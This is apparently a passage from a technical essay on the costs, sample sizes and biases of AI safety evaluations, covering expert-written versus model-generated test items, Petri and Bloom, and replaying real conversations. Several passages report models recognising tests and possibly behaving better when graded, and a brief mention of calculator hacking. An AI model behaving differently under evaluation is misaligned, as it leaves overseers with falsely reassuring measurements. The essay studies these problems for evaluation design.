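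Reviewers find serious errors even in experts' work. In *ATLAS* (2025), a set of 798 science problems, up to three anonymous experts judged each problem before a senior reviewer made the final decision. Among 50 problems that passed the first experts but failed the senior review, 30% had a wrong answer, a wrong fact or a calculation error, and another 24% were too easy. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) reports 945 hours of expert screening, revision and checking for 449 problems, or 2.1 hours per problem kept. *KoBLEX* (2025) had a faster review, paying legal experts about $75 to revise 20 questions and evaluate 60 others, at under two minutes each, but a reviewer with two minutes is unlikely to rework a difficult answer from scratch.

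Scoring rules take more work when the answers are free text. Each EuroExec problem has a checklist of 5 to 10 points, and the 1,346 professional tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026) average 17 criteria each, or nearly 23,000 in all. Labelling CUAD required more than 100 pages of rules and 70 to 100 hours of training for each student. Fixed work like this adds the most time per item when a test is small. If five writers each trained for 70 hours to produce a 50-item test, the training alone would take seven hours per item.

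Test items on dangerous subjects cost more because they must be handled safely. Li and colleagues wanted to publish WMDP without helping attackers, so they asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous steps or is closely related to them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They do not say how much of the $200,000 went on these precautions. The precautions also limit what the test can show. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a weapon, and a multiple-choice score does not measure whether the model would refuse to help.

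### When judging costs more than writing

For most chat prompts, writing is by far the largest cost. An answer from Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 1.7 cents, so even a $4 crowdworker item costs as much as 235 answers. Hard reasoning problems cost more to run. *ATLAS* spent about $3,000 on commercial models, or roughly 16 cents an answer if six models each answered every problem four times. Agent tasks cost even more. At Fable 5.2's prices, the 1.6 million input tokens that VeriHarm-Bench used per candidate item would cost about $13, not counting output.

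Expert judging can cost more than all of these. Two experts graded each answer in EuroExec, and each expert spent about five hours grading the six models' answers to one problem. The whole test took more than 4,000 hours. At $50 an hour, judging one answer would cost about $83, more than writing a WMDP question.

A smaller test would have been enough to rank the six models. In Arnal and colleagues' resampling, 100 problems were typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. Their figures imply that 150 problems would give each of these comparisons at least an 80% chance of significance at the usual 5% level. Grading that many would take about 1,500 hours. They also tried DeepSeek V4-Pro as a judge. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, though its grades exaggerated the gaps between the best and worst.

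### Why old items wear out

Test items lose value in several ways. If they stayed useful forever, a writing cost of $200 would hardly matter, because the same items could test every later model.

The first is leakage. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* describes a set of 147 questions, some of which its makers had put on GitHub. Other websites copied them, and human test-takers could then find the answers with a Google search. The research agent in the study was unaffected because it did not use Google, but a model with a general web search tool could have found the answers too. Published items can also end up in training data.

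In safety testing, leaked test items tend to make a model look safer than it is. A developer may train a model, on purpose or by accident, to refuse the exact requests in a public test, yet the model may still answer them when they are reworded. Angell and colleagues found that a new wording can make a seemingly safe request dangerous, so a test with only the original wordings could then miss most of the risk.

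Models also outgrow their tests, sometimes quickly. The best model scored below 10% on the MATH benchmark in 2021, and scores passed 90% within three years, according to Scale AI. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated.

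A safety test that every model passes is still somewhat more useful than a mathematics test that every model passes. It can no longer rank the models, but it can detect when a new release has started to answer old requests harmfully. That makes it worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence of how a model handles new kinds of request.

A model may also recognise a test, as Kaur warned. This is more likely with well-known items, since the training data may contain the items and papers about them. A search for exact copies may miss a prompt in which a few names have been changed, but the model may still recognise it.

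Items that need expert judges also become harder to reuse when the original judges are no longer available. Arnal and colleagues expect that adding newer models to EuroExec will get harder as they lose access to the people who graded the first six. New graders would apply somewhat different standards, so a fair comparison might require regrading the old answers.

### When to write and when to ask again

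A tester with a limited budget has to choose between writing another item and collecting more answers to the items already written. Let *w* be the cost of writing an item and *c* the cost of running and judging one answer. A test of *n* items with *k* answers each costs

*n*( *w* + *kc* )

and, with the between-prompt and within-prompt variances from the section on repeated answers, its average has variance

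( σ²_between + σ²_within/*k* ) / *n*

For any fixed budget, the best *k* is the one that minimises the product of cost and variance. In that product *n* cancels, which leaves

σ²_between *w* + σ²_within *c* + *k* σ²_between *c* + σ²_within *w*/*k*

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. One grows with *k* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for *k* gives

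*k* = √( (*w*/*c*) × (σ²_within/σ²_between) )

If an item costs $50 to write, an answer costs $0.50 to run and judge, and the two variances are equal, the best number of answers per item is √(100 × 1) = 10. The table shows what $5,000 buys at these prices when the harm rate is 5%.

| Answers per item | Items | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 2.19 points |
| 3 | 97 | 291 | 1.81 points |
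| 10 | 91 | 909 | 1.70 points |
| 30 | 77 | 2,308 | 1.79 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.19 points |

With one answer per item, the tester would have to spend about $8,350 to match the precision of 10 answers per item. But anything from 3 to 30 answers does nearly as well as 10, so rough guesses at the costs and variances are good enough for choosing the number.

The best number of answers to collect per item depends on the ratio of variances. In the earlier table of three models with a 5% harm rate, one model had a 50% risk on one prompt in 10 and no risk on the others. Its variances are nearly equal, so about 10 answers per item is still best. Another model always gave harmful answers to one prompt in 20 and never to the rest, so one answer per item is best. A developer can estimate the ratio from the previous release's results if they include at least two answers to some of the prompts.

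Costs matter just as much. With equal variances and $50 items, the formula gives about 54 answers per item when each answer costs 1.7 cents, though going from 10 answers to 54 saves only about 6% of the cost. At $13 per answer, it gives 2. When experts charge $83 to judge an answer, it gives less than 1, but each item needs at least one answer, so the number is 1.

If *M* models will answer the same items, each extra answer per item costs *Mc* in total, so the best *k* falls by a factor of √*M*. For the $50 items in the example, the best *k* is 10 with one model, 5 with four models, and 1 with a hundred. Testers should therefore write more items when they can use them for many releases, and collect more answers per item when a leak or a rise in scores is likely to end the items' use soon.

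All this applies to estimating the average harm rate over a population of prompts. If the goal is a more precise score on a fixed bank of items, only running the same items again helps. Testing a kind of request that the bank lacks requires new items.

### Experts, crowdworkers and real users

Human-written prompts can come from paid experts, from paid non-experts, or from people who were using a model for their own purposes.

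| Source | Cost | Coverage | Privacy and safety | Fit to the harm rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Roughly $50 to several hundred dollars per item | Severe harms that need special knowledge | Few personal details, but possibly dangerous content | Poor unless the tester knows how common such requests are |
| Crowdworkers | A few dollars | Common harms in ordinary wording | Few personal details | Uncertain, since the writers have no real need for an answer |
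| Real users | Free to write, but costly to find and check | Whatever users already ask | Often personal or confidential | Best, if the sample is random |

Experts are hard to replace when only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. They can also write about harms that no user has attempted yet. But they may phrase a request more precisely than most users would. *LexPilot* chose half of its 16 students from outside law, which suits a test about laypeople, who often leave out facts a lawyer would mention.

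Using few writers reduces how much information a test provides, because one person's items tend to resemble each other. Each of the 16 students wrote 50 requests. If the correlation between scores on the same writer's items were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 3.5, and the 800 requests would provide as much information as about 230 independent ones. Hiring more writers for fewer items each would reduce this loss but would require more recruitment and training.

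Real-world material is often free. The CUAD contracts came from public filings that US law requires companies to make. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that these contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, which helped them find rare clauses and made the set less typical of contracts. Collections of chat messages can also be unrepresentative if they come from volunteers, from one product, or from conversations that a filter has flagged.

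Searching real messages for a rare kind of request also costs money. If one message in 10,000 is of the kind the tester wants, finding 100 examples means screening a million messages, which would cost $1,560 at the price *Who Drifted* gives for its stronger automatic judge. If the screener catches all 100 but also flags 0.1% of the other messages, people must read about 1,100 messages. At the $0.56 per item that *LexPilot* paid its reviewers, that adds about $620, for a total of about $22 per usable prompt. This is less than half the cost of a WMDP question, and the tester also learns how common such requests are, which is needed to turn the test result into a harm rate in use. But a real screener will miss some requests, probably the unusual or disguised ones, so the test won't include them.

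Privacy is the main obstacle to testing with real conversations for anyone outside the developer. People tell chatbots about their health, families and employers, and removing names does not always hide who wrote a message. A developer can replay these conversations internally, as OpenAI did, but usually can't publish them or give them to an outside tester. Removing personal details can also remove the context that made an answer harmful. Past messages were also written to earlier models, so they don't include requests people will make only once a new model can do more.

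A sensible approach is to estimate common harms from a random sample of real messages and pay experts to write test items for the severe or new harms that such a sample will almost never contain. Testers should keep the two results separate unless they know how to weight them. Drafts from a language model are far cheaper than either source. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test on financial documents, model fees were about $0.31 per accepted question, excluding the cost of human checks.

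### Secret or published items

Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they think private tests hold back research. Many developers' tests for dangerous capabilities are private and cover only a few ways of causing harm, so outside researchers can't use them to develop safeguards. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Phan and colleagues invited corrections from the public after releasing their test, even though several rounds of reviewers had already approved the questions. Anyone can run a public test, so results for many models become available. Researchers used such results to calibrate most of the short tests in earlier sections.

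Keeping test items secret protects the money spent on writing them. It also keeps dangerous details away from attackers, which matters more for a safety test than for a mathematics test. But this protection is limited, because an outside tester who uses a commercial model's online service must send the prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep a copy. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the prompts, but the tester may have no way to check. Secret items also need independent reviewers, or nobody outside the team will find wrong answers and unfair scoring rules.

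Phan and colleagues released 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private, so that a model that had merely learned the public questions would do noticeably worse on the private ones. This works best if the private questions are chosen at random, because otherwise the two sets may differ in difficulty.

A small private set can detect only a serious leak. With 100 public and 100 private items and a 5% harm rate on the public ones, the private rate must reach about 17% for the tester to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Detecting a rise from 2% on public items to 4% on private ones would take over 1,100 items in each set. At WMDP's cost per item, the private set alone would cost more than $60,000.

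The best arrangement for a safety test is probably to publish the scoring rules, the method of choosing items and a random sample of the items that are safe to publish, and to have an independent organisation hold the rest. That organisation can release old items as they become less useful and pay for new ones, which makes item writing a regular expense rather than a one-time one.

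## Test items written by language models

A team that can't afford expert writers can have a language model write its test items. Each accepted question in the financial test from the last section cost about 31 cents in model fees. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced the method on a large scale, using models to write 154 sets of test questions. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels the models gave the questions. This agreement shows that the items are valid, meaning that each one tests what it is supposed to test. Estimating a harm rate also requires items that represent the stated population of prompts, and crowdworkers can't check that by reading items one at a time.

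### From a description to a test

Most generation projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. The tester describes the behaviour and what would count as an example of it.
2. A model writes more candidates than the test needs.
3. Filters discard candidates that break the rules. Each filter is usually another model call that checks one rule.
4. A program drops near-duplicates.
5. People read a random sample to estimate how many of the remaining items are faulty.
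6. The tester runs the items, and a judge scores the answers.

The third and fifth steps take the most work. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA (which tests the understanding of negation). The instructions written for crowdworkers worked badly, and the first prompts written for the model produced valid questions 25% of the time for DROP and 38% for CondaQA. The team then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed every filter. After several revisions, all 16 DROP questions in one check were valid, but only about 89% were valid in a sample of 100. By the zero-failure bound, 16 valid questions in a row are compatible with an invalid rate of up to 17%, so a check of that size can't show that a set of questions is free of invalid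 ones.

Automatic filters are quicker but harder to trust. In *BenchBench*, Zheng and Liu (2026) had several models write 16,700 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and about 15,000 passed the filters. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two AI judges on average rated generated mathematics and physics problems higher for clarity and depth than expert-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam. The 16 language researchers whom Gill and colleagues recruited also often preferred generated questions and passages to human-written ones, probably because the generated ones were simpler and followed the rules more closely. But the generated DROP questions were much easier, and five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on them.

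Checking can also use up the savings. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to find out which generated questions had a clear answer. With three answers per question, that is about $4.20 per question, slightly more than the cost given in the last section for having crowdworkers write and vote on a question.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri is one of two widely used tools that Anthropic has released for generating safety tests. It starts from a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the first release, which tested 14 models with 111 seeds. People still do much of the writing. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff brainstorm situations, draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the conversations and revise. Anthropic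 has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that the results will seem more neutral.

The second version has 181 seeds. Two auditors run each seed and three judges score each conversation, which gives 1,086 scores per model. The effective sample size is much smaller, because each seed produces six scores. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on the "largely arbitrary" number of seeds that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. If none of the 70 seeds added since the first release gave an opportunity for a particular behaviour, the average score for that behaviour would fall by 39% even if the model had not changed.

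*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. One model call analyses the behaviour, another invents scenarios, a third plays out the conversations, and a fourth scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the "elicitation rate", the share of conversations that score at least 7. The team built tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. A conversation ends when the behaviour appears or when it reaches a turn limit. The rate is therefore the chance that the behaviour appears at least once within that limit, which is closer to a worst-case measure than to a rate per answer.

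To validate Bloom, its developers gave ten models system prompts that caused odd behaviours, such as flattery, and compared each with the same model without the prompt. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. It didn't separate the tenth because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The developers also scored 40 conversations by hand to check the models used as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though the team had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes.

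Both checks show that Bloom gives higher scores to models with more of a behaviour, at least when the difference is large. They don't show that a particular elicitation rate, such as 20%, is correct, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. One altered model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its average score was about six points above the ordinary model's when Opus 4.1 played the user, but about one point above it on the same scenarios when GPT-5 did.

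### What 10,000 generated items are worth

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 5%. A test of 100 representative human-written items has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and if five answers are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. If a language model is used to generate 10,000 items and the tested model gives harmful answers to 2% of them, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. This interval is far narrower but excludes the true rate.

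A test of only 53 representative items has a standard error of 3 points, so its typical error is as large as that of the second team's 10,000 generated items. The generated items would cost $3,100 at 31 cents each, and the 53 human-written ones would cost about $2,900 at WMDP's $55 per question. Generating more items barely improves accuracy. The first 100 are as accurate as about 43 representative items, and all 10,000 are only as accurate as 53.

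Comparing models is safer if the bias is the same for each, but the evidence on this is mixed. In Gill and colleagues' study, the five models ranked in the same order on generated DROP questions as on human-written ones, despite the large rise in scores. On CondaQA, Llama 3.3 70B fell from first place to last by the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. The percentages imply that each test had only about 44 groups of four versions, so chance could explain part of that drop.

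*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for search engines. Systems scored higher on generated queries than on real ones, but their ranking changed less. On a quality score from 0 to 1, a query written by GPT-4 raised the result by 0.06, and using GPT-4 as the judge raised it by 0.21. Systems built on GPT models tended to gain most from tests that GPT-4 helped make. These figures are rough because the collection had only 18 GPT-4 queries, but a developer that uses its own model to write tests should check for the same bias.

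### Where the gap comes from

Models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The traditional tests included standard coding and mathematics tests, so the problem isn't confined to generated items. In the alignment tests, the tested model's reasoning mentioned a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves better when it expects to be graded, the measured harm rate will be too low.

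Making prompts more realistic has helped only partly. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), rewriting test prompts raised the share that a classifier labeled similar to real use from 14.8% to 26.4%. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test. But the more realistic scenarios also made the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, and some models misbehaved less because they missed it. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* traces the remaining problem to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared generated conversations with real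 ones on the same tasks. An improved version of Petri consistently produced more realistic conversations than the original, but in some settings they still rarely looked more realistic than the real ones.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents completed 61% of tasks with human users, 40% when an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B played the user, and 22% with a specialised simulator called UserLM. After the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment, the rates were 75%, 53% and 70%. This correction nearly closed the gap with human users for UserLM but not for Llama, and a tester could not have known that without the human results.

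Generated items also tend to be repetitive. In one of Bloom's settings, a test of 50 items consists of ten scenarios plus four variations on each. Near-duplicates lower the effective sample size, but missing kinds of item are worse because they bias the result, and removing duplicates can't fill these gaps. There is also no simple sign of the gaps, since generated queries were longer than real ones in the search study, while generated CondaQA questions were shorter than human-written ones.

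A model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to write them. Bloom passes its analysis of the behaviour from stage to stage partly to prevent such refusals. A model may also fail to write items about its own blind spots, according to *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab. The tester can use a different company's model, but that introduces a different bias. When Gupta and colleagues had models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

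Filters that keep only the items a model fails, like those in the last section, can push the measured rate the other way. A tester who saves the discarded candidates can easily correct this bias. Suppose 10,000 candidates represent real requests, and a tester keeps the 1,000 that an older model answered harmfully. If a new model answers 400 of those harmfully and 100 of the other 9,000, the test gives 40% instead of the true 5%. The tester can bring the estimate back to about 5% by also running a random 900 of the discarded candidates and counting each of those results ten times.

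### Can a few human-written items correct the rest?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects only the verdicts on a test's prompts, so it can't fix a test whose prompts are wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes using PPI to combine a large synthetic test with a small human one, but the lab's formula has the same limit because it compares two verdicts on the same item.

Applying the same arithmetic to two unrelated sets of prompts does not improve the estimate. The tester would take the harm rate on the generated items, add the rate on the human-written items, and subtract the rate on the generated items. The generated rate cancels, which leaves the human-written rate with its original standard error.

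Reweighting can correct the mix of topics in a test, but not unrepresentative items within a topic. Suppose half of real harmful requests concern weapons and half fraud, and the tested model's harm rates are 9% on weapons and 1% on fraud, or 5% overall. If the generator refuses to write 80% of the weapons items, they make up only a sixth of the test, and the measured harm rate falls to 2.3%. Giving each topic half the weight restores the 5% if the items the generator does write are typical of their topics. But if it writes only mild weapons requests, which the tested model answers harmfully 3% of the time, the reweighted rate is 2%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of simulated consumer panels, likewise states that reweighting stays biased when the two populations respond differently even after they are matched on observable characteristics.

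A small human-written set can reveal a large bias but will often miss a moderate one. In the 10,000-item example, 100 human-written items would show a significant difference from the generated rate of 2% only about 38% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 human-written items. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests that 20 to 50 are enough to check whether generated items have the right difficulties. It advises accepting the generated items if the two sets of difficulties have a correlation above 0.8. This advice is based on a simulation. With 20 pairs of items, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.55 and 0.92. Estimating the difficulties also requires results from many models.

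Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, found a way to make generated texts useful. Instead of asking GPT-4o for new texts in general, they had it write each one from a particular real text, so that results on the two tend to rise and fall together. The method then works much like PPI with a tuned weight:

1. People label a small random sample of the real texts.
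2. The model labels all the real texts, writes a companion to each one, and labels the companions.
3. On the sample with human labels, the program measures how closely errors in the human-labelled estimate follow those in the model's results.
4. It uses the model's results on the full set to adjust the human-labelled estimate, and gives them little weight if the connection is weak.

Byun and colleagues tested the combined method on four social science questions, such as whether hedging makes online requests seem less polite. The generated data alone gave badly biased answers. The combined method could reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, and it did better than the same method without the companion texts. They warn that the intervals may be too narrow when there are very few labels.

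The method reduces the need for human labels, but it still requires many real, unlabelled texts, which is a difficulty for safety testing. A developer with a million user messages has enough of them. A team with only 100 real prompts, all labelled, gains nothing from the method because its labelled sample is already the full set.

The other option is to measure how test results relate to real use and apply that relationship to the next model. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's hard prompts, which come from real conversations but are as unrepresentative as many generated sets. They used data from three earlier models to fit a straight line for each of nine kinds of disallowed content, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the hard prompts to the logarithm of the rate in real use. They then used the lines to predict GPT-5.4's failure rates in real use.

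Their figures for hateful content show how unstable such a link can be:

| Model | Unsafe answers to hard prompts | Cases per 100,000 answers in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

A line fitted to the first three models predicted about 19 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, half the actual number. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same rate in real use, although their failure rates on the hard prompts differed nearly threefold. Replaying real conversations predicted 25 cases per 100,000, and replay was more accurate than the fitted lines in six of the nine categories. Its advantage came mainly from the four categories that had changed most, and it was more accurate in all of them. Three points per line make this a weak test of line fitting, but few developers will have many more releases to fit.

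Outside testers can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates they predicted from these were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. 64% of the time, the old conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better. That is a modest result, but it means that for ordinary chat, old prompts from real users have a measured link to current use, which a newly generated set lacks until someone tests it.

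### Finding failures and estimating rates

Biased generation helps when the goal is to find failures. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 100,000 real conversations but in one of every five that an auditor steers towards it. Twenty steered conversations would have a 99% chance of revealing the fault, whereas it would take about 300,000 randomly chosen real conversations to have a 95% chance. Petri suits this kind of work because its auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, and Anthropic has its judges pick out the most worrying conversations for people to read.

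The one-in-five figure measures how well the search works. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. But a model writes Bloom's scenarios to draw the behaviour out, so Bloom's result isn't a harm rate in real use either.

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would have found the fault in an unsafe model. Kaur compares the search's success rates against unsafe and safe models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed search is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the ratio is only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to have the fault, much as Bloom's developers did with their altered models. A search that adapts each prompt to the last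 answer counts as one trial, however many prompts it sends.

Testers can use replayed conversations both to search for faults and to estimate how often they occur. Williams and colleagues' automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. It would also have given a rough rate, because the prompts were a random sample of eligible real prompts. But such an audit misses rare faults. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only faults more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the audit notices any new fault that occurs at least ten times.
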